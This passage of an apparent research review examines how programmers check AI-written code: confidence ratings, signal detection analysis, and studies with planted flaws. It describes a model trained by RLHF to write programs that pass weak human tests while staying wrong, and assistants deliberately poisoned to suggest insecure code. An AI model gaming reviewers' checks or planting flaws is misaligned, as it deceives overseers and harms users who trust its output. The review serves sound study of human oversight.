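With Gemini, confidence and security both rose a little, but the researchers measured them on different scales, so the two increases can't be compared. Of the three experiments, only the Stanford one clearly suggests that AI help made people more overconfident. The assisted group was more confident on every task, but its solutions were less often secure on four of the five.

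An assistant can do harm without making developers more overconfident. On the mail task, developers with Copilot produced 20 working but insecure programs, compared with 10 from those without it. People deploy programs that work, so the same misplaced confidence can put twice as many insecure programs into use. Acar and colleagues found a similar pattern with Stack Overflow before AI assistants existed.

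### Comparing only the people who got it wrong

Some of the Stanford ratings cover only participants whose code was insecure, such as the averages of 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it on the encryption task. This comparison can suggest that an assistant raised people's confidence when it did not, though these participants seem a natural group to examine because they should have been less sure.

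Suppose each group has 50 experienced programmers, who always rate the security of their code at 4, and 50 beginners, who always rate theirs at 2. Without an assistant, all the experienced programmers write secure code and all the beginners write insecure code. With an assistant, 30 of the experienced programmers accept a flawed suggestion, but everyone's ratings stay the same.

| Invented figures | Without assistant | With assistant |
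|---|---|---|
| Beginners with insecure code (rating 2) | 50 | 50 |
| Experienced programmers with insecure code (rating 4) | 0 | 30 |
| Experienced programmers with secure code (rating 4) | 50 | 20 |
| Mean rating, everyone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean rating, insecure code only | 2.0 | 2.75 |

The average rating among people with insecure code rises from 2.0 to 2.75 only because different people now belong to that group. Random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable, but not the people within each who wrote insecure code. The assistant did increase overconfidence in this example, since 30 people are now wrong about their code, but it did so by making the code worse. A researcher who concluded that AI help makes people feel secure would look for the wrong remedy.

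Comparing all participants avoids this problem, and Perry and colleagues' claim still holds. The gap between 3.5 and 2.0 deserves less weight, especially because only two or three control participants wrote insecure encryption code.

### What a single rating leaves out

Two groups can give the same average confidence ratings even if one is better at knowing which of its programs are good. Psychologists therefore measure both calibration, which is how closely average confidence matches average performance, and sensitivity, which is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

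*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 learners predicted how many of six test questions they would get right. Learners in every condition did better than they predicted. Those without AI help underestimated themselves by 0.93 questions on average, and those with plain AI help by 0.53. The researchers also measured sensitivity, which is how often a learner gave a right answer a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. Neither measure differed significantly between the experiment's five conditions.

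One rating of one program can't measure a person's sensitivity. Researchers can still check whether more confident people write better code, but only if some of the code is good, and Mousavi and colleagues had no fully secure programs. Jost and colleagues had varied audit scores, but participants' confidence in their secure-programming skills, measured by questionnaire, did not predict those scores (p = 0.35). So these developers' general confidence was a poor guide to the security of their code, with or without AI.

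Other work outside programming is less reassuring about AI help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes a planning task in which greater confidence went with more complete answers among people who declined AI advice, but with less complete answers among those who asked for it. The participants chose whether to ask, so people who are poor judges of their own work may have been more likely to want advice. These results make it plausible that AI help makes programmers more overconfident, but they can't replace an audit of code.

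Programmers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown is probably out of date. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the same developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers this estimate unreliable too, because many developers avoided the study or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. In a May survey of 349 technical workers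 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. The parallel with security is loose, but the trial is good evidence that people can do the same kind of work with and without AI and still be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

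### Whether people act on their doubts

If ratings express real belief, people who doubt their code should act on that doubt. Mousavi and colleagues looked for signs of this in developers' prompts to Copilot. Seven of the 44 developers mentioned security, but five of them had copied the wording from the task description, and only two raised the subject deliberately.

One of the two developers told Copilot to act as a security expert on the connection task. Its first reply still contained all three kinds of mistake that the audit found on that task. One was code that accepted any certificate, which the reply warned should be replaced before real use. When the developer asked Copilot to check again, it fixed the certificate problem. The other developer got the mail program working, asked for a security review, got advice on storing credentials safely, and left the task without fixing the problems.

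The researchers later tested what the other developers could have learned by asking for a security review. They added "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices" to the end of 38 surviving Copilot chats.

| Mistake | Copilot's response to the follow-up prompt |
|---|---|
| Connection: outdated or unspecified protocol version | Fixed 13 of 14 cases and gave relevant advice in the other |
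| Connection: accepts any certificate | Fixed the only case |
| Connection: no check of the server's hostname | Fixed 42% of cases and gave relevant advice in 45% of the rest |
| Mail: application's secret stored unprotected | Warned against it, but couldn't undo it |
| Mail: access tokens stored unencrypted | Suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which the researchers judged inadequate |
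| Mail: three missing protections in the exchange with Google | No fix and no advice |

On the connection task, one extra sentence asking for a review would have given most developers a reason to doubt their code, and often a fix. About a third of the hostname mistakes would still have gone unfixed and unmentioned. On the mail task, the review missed three serious problems. A developer might reasonably feel surer after such a review even though the program was still insecure, so asking for one could itself add to overconfidence. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, and current models may well catch more problems.

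The small number of security prompts doesn't prove that the developers felt sure, because people also accept code they say they distrust. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 61 students in an undergraduate security class, all of whom had used AI for programming. About half (31) distrusted the security of AI-written code, and 11 trusted it. The researchers then gave students two tasks that didn't mention security and an assistant secretly trained to suggest insecure code.

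One suggestion encrypted data with a method that leaves patterns in the original visible. The other ran system commands in a way that could let a user add their own. Both ran without errors, and over 95% of students accepted the insecure suggestion. At least some students who had expressed distrust must have accepted it.

Park and colleagues had no comparison group working without AI, and they asked about AI code in general rather than the programs students submitted, so their results can't show that AI help makes people overconfident. The results do give reason to doubt that what people tell researchers about security matches what they do, which weakens any argument that treats ratings as a measure of belief.

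Professionals showed the same gap. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 software engineers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Most engineers rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10. Although they had just discussed security, all 14 left it out of their first prompt, according to most of the paper (one passage puts the number at 12).

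Only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned about attacks that overload a server. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

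Bappy and colleagues expected that engineers who learned to program before AI tools might behave differently from those who had always had them. They grouped participants by whether they started work before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, or from 2024 onwards. Problems were caught by 1 of 6 people in the first cohort, 1 of 4 in the second and 0 of 4 in the third. The researchers conclude that cohort did not reliably predict performance, but with so few participants the study could hardly have detected a difference. The engineers also chose their own tasks, and the cohort that supposedly started before 2022 includes three people with only two or three years' experience.

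The study had no control group, so it can't show that AI made these engineers less careful either. One of them gave another reason for being satisfied with the code, saying that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". A participant with that attitude might call code secure because it seems good enough for an experiment. Perry, Mousavi and Jost and their colleagues all paid participants a fixed amount, so an inflated rating didn't reduce their pay. A bonus for correctly predicting the audit's result would give participants a reason to report what they believe.

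## How much people check and why checking can fail

Suppose a programmer accepts the /safedir function, which lets people read forbidden files by putting two dots in the path. That false acceptance could have at least four explanations:

- **Too little effort.** The programmer glanced at the code and ran it once.
- **Too little skill.** The programmer read every line but didn't know the two-dot trick.
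- **Tests aimed at the wrong inputs.** The programmer knew about the dots but tried twenty ordinary paths and none with dots.
- **A low bar for saying yes.** The programmer suspected a problem and submitted the function anyway.

The hidden answer key gives the same result in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Extra time may help a hurried programmer, but not one who has never heard of the trick.

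### Separating ability from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory separates the low bar from the other three explanations. In this theory, a reviewer who checks a program forms an impression of how sound it is. Correct programs usually make a better impression than faulty ones, but some faulty programs make a better impression than some correct ones. The reviewer accepts a program if the impression clears some bar.

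Two numbers then describe a reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and faulty programs make, measured in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell them apart. The threshold, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a negative value means that the reviewer accepts readily. Both follow from two acceptance rates:

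- d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of faulty programs accepted)
- c = −½ × [z(share of correct programs accepted) + z(share of faulty programs accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The invented reviewers Ines and Karl, who each judged 60 correct and 40 faulty programs, come out like this:

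| Invented figures | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Faulty programs accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.62 | 0.33 |

Ines and Karl are almost equally good at telling correct programs from faulty ones. If Ines kept the same sensitivity but adopted Karl's threshold, Ines would accept about 11% of faulty programs instead of 40%, and about 71% of correct ones instead of 93%. Ines accepts so many faulty programs mostly because of a lenient threshold, so training Ines to read code better would not fix most of the problem.

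Accepting a program without high confidence that it is correct can be reasonable. If accepting an incorrect program causes a loss of L and rejecting a correct one causes a loss of M, accepting is the better choice when the program's chance of being correct exceeds L ÷ (L + M). This threshold is 50% when the losses are equal and 90% when L is nine times M. Participants who receive a flat payment in an experiment lose nothing by accepting an incorrect program, so it is unsurprising if they set a low threshold.

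Too little effort, too little skill and badly aimed tests all reduce sensitivity, so researchers can't tell them apart from acceptance rates alone. They also need records of what people did.

| Explanation | What the data would show | What would reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | Little reading, few tests | More time or higher stakes |
| Too little skill | Careful reading, but the reviewer doesn't recognise the fault | A more expert reviewer with the same time |
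| Wrong inputs | Every test passes, though other inputs fail | Different tests, even if no more of them |
| Low bar | High acceptance of correct and faulty programs alike, sometimes with stated doubts | A higher cost for accepting faults |

Signal detection also requires judgments of both correct and faulty programs. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, over 95% of students accepted an insecure suggestion. They may have been unable to see the problem, or they might have accepted nearly anything, and the acceptance rate for insecure code can't distinguish between the two.

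### Ten students and two versions of a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) suspected that this training could teach a model to give answers that look right but aren't. They tested this in a judgement study using programming problems and questions about long texts.

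For the programming half, the researchers first ran a pilot to see how people check programs. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a model on them directly, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, meaning those that the untrained model's programs passed most often.

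The problems came from APPS, the collection of programming problems that Li and colleagues also examined. They had an average of about 34 hidden tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. The researchers trained a small coding model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the sample solutions, then trained it further with the two-test reward. For each of 250 problems, they collected one program the model wrote before this further training and one it wrote afterward.

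Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice. They rated their confidence that each program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as acceptance.

| | Before the two-test training | After it |
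|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Acceptance rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the students judged faulty solutions to the same problems.

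These figures also show which kind of error increased. Wrong verdicts are false acceptances plus false rejections. Accepted programs are the correct ones, minus false rejections, plus false acceptances. With every quantity as a share of all programs, the changes are therefore:

- change in false acceptances = ½ × (14.4 + 14.3 − change in correct programs)
- change in false rejections = ½ × (14.4 − 14.3 + change in correct programs)

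If the share of correct programs stayed the same, false acceptances rose by about 14 points and false rejections hardly changed. If that share rose by 2 points, false acceptances rose by about 13 points and false rejections by about 1.

The students' acceptance of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, but they rejected about as many correct programs as before, so they found it harder to tell the two apart. If they had only become more willing to accept programs, they would also have rejected fewer correct ones. Assuming their acceptance of correct programs was unchanged, d′, which measures how well they distinguished the two kinds, fell by about 0.48. The same ten students judged both sets, so the drop came from the AI's training, which made the faulty programs harder to recognise, and not from a change in the students' skill.

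Reduced effort can't explain the increase either. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. But they had only 600 seconds per program and were already using about 90% of that before the programs changed, so they couldn't spend much longer checking the harder ones. With an hour for each, they might have caught many more faults.

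### How the faulty programs passed

Before the two-test training, a faulty program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After it, faulty programs often passed all three to five of a student's tests. The model had never seen these tests, but they were simple, and it had learned to pass simple tests.

This can happen with one of the problems, in which people queue for a 25-ruble cinema ticket, each with a single 25, 50 or 100 ruble note, and the program must say whether the clerk can always give change. When someone pays with a 50, a faulty program might check only whether the previous customer paid with a 25. It would correctly answer yes for the queue 25, 50 and no for a single customer with a 50. But it would wrongly answer no for the queue 25, 25, 50, 50, because it doesn't count the 25 the clerk still has from earlier. Someone who tests only queues of one or two people won't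 find this error.

Wen and colleagues describe a program that passed four of a student's tests, and the student was completely sure that it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests. If four tests had been drawn independently at random from the hidden suite, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance (0.268⁴) of passing them all, so the student's tests must have differed systematically from the hidden ones. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it may be extreme, but it clearly shows tests aimed at the wrong inputs.

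The later programs were also harder to read. Faulty ones contained fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and had more possible paths through the code. For one problem, the earlier program passed 58.1% of the hidden tests and the later one 32.6%. A student found the missing condition in the earlier program by reading it. The later program was so tangled that the student relied on three tests instead, all of which it passed.

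The students often looked first for code that would crash in unusual cases. In the cinema problem, the earlier program looked at the previous two customers without checking that two existed, and the student spotted this easily. The later program avoided that mistake but was still wrong. The student wrote five tests for it and accepted it when it passed them.

All ten students were experienced Python programmers, and Wen and colleagues didn't compare them with more or less skilled programmers. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a lack of skill as a reason their checks failed. More skilled reviewers might have understood the tangled code or thought of longer queues.

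### Doubts about the experiment

The training reward was designed to imitate weak checks, so it may be unsurprising that the resulting programs fooled people who check weakly. Wen and colleagues defend the reward by comparing it with human verdicts. Passing the two simplest tests correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. Passing all the hidden tests correlated at only 0.49. The two tests therefore imitated these students fairly well under a ten-minute limit. They are a poorer guide to what happens when developers train a model on real human ratings, which nobody did in the programming half of the study.

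This objection matters less for the study of checking. The same people put in about the same effort and accepted many more faulty programs, whatever caused the programs to change.

The researchers also trained a version of the model with all the hidden tests as the reward, and had people judge its programs for 160 of the problems. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. So whether further training makes faults harder to see depends on what the training rewards.

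Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in the experiment's code. During training, the software cut about a third of the programming prompts short, so the model sometimes had to solve a problem without seeing all of it. The software also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest this limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read.

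They found worse problems in the question-answering half, where the model usually saw too little of the text to work out the answer. After they fixed these and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading effect disappeared from their automatic measures. But they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat either human study, so their criticism is a strong reason to distrust the question-answering result but a weaker reason to distrust the programming result. The length limit could explain part of the loss of readability, but it is a less plausible explanation for the programs passing simple tests, because the reward directly encouraged that. The model trained on all the tests also misled people much less, though it presumably had the same limit.

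Ten people is a small sample. The error rate rose for nine of them, and the researchers' paired t-test gave p = 0.049, barely under the usual 0.05 threshold. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each person's change, gives p = 0.02 (own calculation). The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly reliable, but its size is much less certain.

Wen and colleagues had also selected these ten from 20 people they hired, dropping the rest after a trial round for cheating with a chatbot or for carelessness, such as writing tests in the wrong format. This selection makes laziness a less likely explanation, but a less carefully chosen group might have accepted even more faulty programs.

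The payments distorted stated confidence. A right verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. "Unsure" earned $2, a wrong verdict at 75% earned $2, and a wrong verdict at full confidence earned $1. If p is a student's chance of being right, the expected payments are:

- full confidence: 9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- 75% confidence: 4p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- unsure: 2

Full confidence pays best whenever p is above 1/6. Anyone who picks the likelier side has a p of at least 1/2, so a student who cared only about money would always have claimed to be certain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence figures aren't true probabilities. But money wasn't the students' only concern, since after the two-test training they mostly accepted the additional faulty programs at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

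The payments probably had a smaller effect on the verdicts, because a right "yes" and a right "no" earned the same amount. But they did discourage students from answering "unsure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. Some students may have guessed "correct" instead of abstaining, perhaps more often with the tangled programs.

Finally, the study used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is very small by current standards. A stronger model would solve many of these problems outright, so 47.9% is not an estimate of how many faulty programs people accept today. People's simple tests became much less useful once a model had been trained to pass tests like them, and that result is more likely to hold for newer models.

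### How long people spend checking

In ordinary AI-assisted programming, people choose how long to spend checking each program. In their trial with experienced open-source developers, Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of 44 tasks and found that developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Yet 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI code.

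Those two figures may be compatible. On a two-hour task, 9% is about 11 minutes, which is long enough to read a short change. The share also depends on what counts as checking. According to *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), Mozannar and colleagues analysed 21 developers' sessions with Copilot and found that 38% of the time went to a much broader set of activities, which covered thinking about suggestions, debugging, testing and editing.

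People who use coding agents have more code to check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. 52% said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, and 69% said line-by-line review can't keep up. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth gave both answers, so some evidently don't take "carefully review" to mean reading every line.

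An eye-tracking experiment compares what people say with what they do more directly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. Humans had written all of the code before Copilot and ChatGPT existed, except for faults that the researchers added. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. They showed the same passage with the label to some participants and without it to others, so any difference in behaviour came from the label.

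People looked longer at code labelled as AI-written. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage, but there was hardly any difference on very short passages. Close reading usually goes with shorter jumps between the points where the eyes stop, but the label made no difference to the length of these jumps. Many participants said they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they looked at it longer.

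Khojah and colleagues didn't score how many of the planted faults participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra seconds were useful. The researchers also told participants that their reviews wouldn't be scored, which may have led them to read less closely than they do at work.

### What people do when they check

Running the code is the most common check in several of these studies. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted roughly 500 scientists' descriptions of how they checked AI code. About 53% ran it to see whether it worked without errors, 19% read it, and 16% looked at a plot or other picture it produced. Only 2.8% mentioned unit tests or a test suite.

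A scientist who runs the code on the data at hand is sensibly testing the input that matters most at that moment. But it is often the only input tested, and a plot can look plausible even when the calculation is wrong. These answers suggest that badly chosen inputs are a common weakness outside the laboratory too, although people may have left some checks out of their short descriptions.

Tang and colleagues logged every action in the code editor while 28 people, mostly students, repaired Java code that Copilot had written. On average, participants ran the program 7.5 times and used the debugger 2.4 times per task. They also repeatedly looked back and forth between the code and the comments containing the instructions given to Copilot. Some said they were checking whether the code followed the instructions.

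Developers who use an agent may hardly read the code. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot's agent to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. Participants could run the researchers' 136 tests at any time but couldn't read them. They had to pass all the tests for one task before starting the next, and afterwards they explained how their solution worked.

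Four participants passed many tests and explained their work well. They spent 24.7% of the session watching the agent and 1.5% looking at source files, which is at most about two minutes, since sessions lasted up to two and a quarter hours. Another participant passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, and said "I didn't really look at any files".

The recordings probably understate how much participants read, because the researchers counted time on Copilot's replies and previews of its edits separately. Participants also had little need to read the code when they could run the tests to decide whether to continue. As in the student homework that Smith and colleagues studied, unlimited access to test results made passing the tests the goal. Qiao and colleagues chose a realistic task, but their design can't show how many of these developers would have noticed a fault that the tests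 missed.

The participants who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests themselves. They may have treated the agent's check as a replacement for their own. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were ten participants and one category contained a single person.

Keystroke logs from an introductory programming course show less of a decline in effort. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compares logs from before and after the teachers allowed AI. Students pasted larger blocks of code once AI was allowed, but they typed about as much and spent about as much time on assignments as before. They knew they would have to discuss their code in an interview, which the researchers think kept them engaged.

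Logs of accepted work are harder to interpret. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), an analysis of open-source projects, developers accepted 74.1% of coding agents' proposed changes without modification. They could have reviewed the code carefully and found nothing to fix, or accepted it without reading it. Occasional contributors were also more likely than core developers to merge an agent's changes without running the project's automatic checks, which is more informative because running them takes little effort.

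### Whether more checking catches more faults

Tang and colleagues could relate effort to results because they knew which faults the Java programs contained. They told 14 of the 28 participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the faults, and the others fixed 44.6% (p = 0.042). The informed group also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload, so the extra effort probably helped.

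Even so, the informed group left about 42% of the faults unfixed. All participants knew they were supposed to check and repair the code, so low standards for accepting it can't explain much of this. Some ran out of time in the 20 minutes allowed for each program, and some may have found faults they couldn't repair. Twelve of the 28 had only just finished an introductory Java course, so lack of skill is also a likely cause.

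Beginners can succeed even when AI-written code contains very small faults. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers planted bugs, such as a changed operator or number, in AI-written code for students. Of 2,636 sessions with 917 students, 89.6% ended in success. A session could include several exchanges with the AI, so this figure doesn't show how many bugs the students missed at first.

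Another experiment asked programmers to judge assertions, which are short statements of what must be true when a program runs. For a sorting function, one assertion might be that each number in the result is at least as large as the one before it. This is true of every correct result but is too weak, because a function that always returns an empty list would also satisfy it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that participants were much better at recognising correct assertions than at catching incorrect ones. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They spent about the same time on correct assertions whether they judged them rightly or wrongly.

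The 26-second difference doesn't show that more time would have prevented the mistakes, because the researchers didn't assign people to work quickly or slowly. Catching an error may take longer because the person stops to confirm it. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through a counterexample, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. People who never became suspicious had no reason to look for a counterexample. Participants were also about as confident when their verdicts were wrong as when they were right, so they couldn't rely on their confidence to tell them when to check further.

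In signal detection terms, people who recognise correct items more often than they catch faulty ones have a threshold below zero, as Ines does. So these programmers had a low threshold for accepting code as well as limited sensitivity. The threshold may be low partly because AI systems present their answers as recommendations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI advice and found that recommendations led people to demand less evidence before deciding, though their overall accuracy hardly changed. When the system helped people examine hypotheses instead, their thresholds stayed close to those of people without AI. Expertise in the subject did not protect people from the shift caused by recommendations.

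## What helps programmers catch flawed suggestions

To learn what makes people look for faults, researchers need to know that each participant's code had a fault to notice. They can't be sure of this with an ordinary assistant, because it gives different people different code. One participant may receive a flawed file check and another a sound one. If the second participant submits a secure program, researchers learn little about that person's ability to catch the flaw.

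Some researchers choose a flaw in advance and plant it in the code suggested to every participant. The share of participants who reject or repair the flaw directly measures the detection rate.

This design is somewhat less realistic because it measures how often people accept a flaw once it appears, not how often it appears. If an assistant suggests a certain flaw in a fraction f of cases, and people accept it in a fraction a of those, then about f × a of all programs will contain the flaw because the assistant suggested it. With an acceptance rate of 80%, the flaw ends up in 80% of programs if the assistant always suggests it, but in 4% if the assistant suggests it one time in twenty.

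Planting a flaw requires deception, since participants who knew about it would look for it. Some may leave thinking the code they saw is good practice and use it again at work. Researchers therefore have a duty to debrief participants by explaining afterwards what was wrong and how to fix it.

### Thirty developers with a compromised assistant

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Lee and colleagues (2023) planted flaws in the suggestions given to professional developers. They recruited 30 people from three companies, who averaged ten years of programming experience. Ten used a tool that generated whole snippets from a description, ten used a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Each group included four people who worked in cybersecurity. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about security.

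The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's numerical address by running a system command. The assistants' suggestions for these tasks contained four flaws:

- an encryption key written into the code, where it never changes
- an encryption mode called ECB, which leaves patterns in the data visible
- a database command open to SQL injection
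- a setting that can let a user's text run as a system command

The table shows how many developers wrote code with each weakness. The numbers in brackets are those who took it from the planted suggestion.

| Weakness | Code generation | Code completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
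| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Developers with code generation accepted 33 of the 40 planted flaws, compared with 13 of 40 for those with code completion. Nine of ten developers with code generation accepted the planted SQL flaw, but nine of ten without any AI tool also wrote injectable code, so the assistant didn't make that flaw more common. Code generation does seem to have made the other three weaknesses more common.

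Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005), but their test treats up to four results from the same developer as if they came from four different people. Fisher's exact test, comparing the code-generation group with the no-tool group separately for each weakness, gives p = 0.01 for the fixed key, 0.005 for the encryption mode, 0.07 for command injection and 1 for SQL injection (own calculation). The encryption results are therefore reasonably strong even with groups of ten. But they concern an assistant altered to give bad advice, so they can't be used to estimate the harm from an ordinary one.

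The 13 of 40 for completion isn't a true acceptance rate either, because many people in that group never saw the flawed suggestion. They began by searching the web and copied a complete example, which left the tool nothing to complete.

Developers without a tool were mostly protected by good defaults. Eight of the ten wrote safe code for the system command because they left a setting at its safe default. Several got a secure encryption mode from a web page or the official documentation. The only person in this group who avoided SQL injection said they did so by accident while removing errors. Unlike developers using code generation, these people didn't need to recognise the flaws.

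Security expertise helped little. None of the eight security specialists with an AI tool used a secure encryption key, compared with 2 of the 12 other developers. One specialist had chosen a sound encryption mode, but accepted the tool's switch to the insecure ECB mode while fixing an unrelated error. Several specialists blamed the time limit.

On the encryption and address tasks, all three groups had little confidence that they understood their own code, so high confidence wasn't the cause. The programmers with code generation still found the tasks easy, and they submitted the output after checking that it looked right.

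The few rejections are hard to interpret. One developer, who was thinking mainly about whether the code would work, rejected two suggestions after doubting the tool's reliability. Someone with that attitude might reject good code just as often, but the experiment couldn't test this because every task included a flaw. Another developer received credit for blocking command injection with a filter, but the published code blocks only the characters "|" and "%". A semicolon also separates commands on many systems, so the true count for code generation may be 8 of 10.

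The researchers put their tool in Microsoft's public catalogue of editor extensions to make it look real. To protect outsiders, they added a warning to its description and ran its server only during the study.

### Warnings and instructions

The simplest aid is to tell programmers that the assistant may be wrong. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three conditions, a ChatGPT-like assistant suggested MD5, an old hash function that is too fast to protect passwords. They examined three remedies: prompts to think about security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and published guidelines on storing passwords.

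All three made developers more aware of security. But 32% of the people notified that the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak solution, believing it was secure, and many were confident about it. A warning can make people think about security without teaching them to tell a weak hash function from a strong one. The 32% figure alone doesn't show how much the warnings helped, because that requires a comparison with how many people accept the same suggestion without a warning.

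Direct instructions look more promising. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier password-storage experiments now that AI assistants are common, with 21 students in a laboratory and 80 freelancers online. They gave some participants the instruction "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", told others to use an AI tool of their choice, and gave the rest either both instructions or neither.

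Among the freelancers, the security instruction significantly raised security scores, and adding the instruction to use AI didn't weaken the effect. Freelancers who used AI with security in mind scored higher than people who didn't use AI. Participants could use AI in any condition, so this difference partly reflects who chose to use it.

Yardim and colleagues did not plant a flaw, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that anyone got better at spotting bad code. A developer told to store passwords securely can pass that instruction on to the assistant and get better code from the start. This is just as good for the finished software, but it offers no protection when the assistant still gets the security wrong.

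### Tests that the AI proposes

Other aids are built into the programming tool. They may help people catch more faults, but they may also make people reject more good code, or feel more confident without catching more faults. A higher detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that an aid is useful overall.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, designed a system called TiCoder for people who can't think of revealing tests, a weakness that also showed in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns true only for two groups of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore, such as "aa_bb". TiCoder works in four steps:

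1. The AI writes several versions of the function and a set of tests.
2. The system runs every test on every version.
3. It shows the programmer the most informative test, for example whether "aa_bb_cc" should give true.
4. The programmer says no, and the system discards every version that returns true for that input.

The last two steps can be repeated with further tests. The most informative test is the one that divides the remaining versions most evenly. If n₁ versions pass a test and n₂ fail it, its score is

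score = min(n₁, n₂) ÷ max(n₁, n₂)

Suppose there are eight versions. A test that four pass and four fail scores 1, and it removes four versions whatever the programmer answers. Three even splits in a row would leave one version. A test that seven pass and one fails scores 1/7, and a test with the same result for all eight scores 0.

TiCoder is good at settling questions on which the AI's answers differ, but this ranking makes it poor at revealing mistakes they share, including security flaws. For example, if all eight versions of the /safedir function check only how the path begins, they will all open /safedir/../home/notes.txt. The test that would expose the flaw then scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list.

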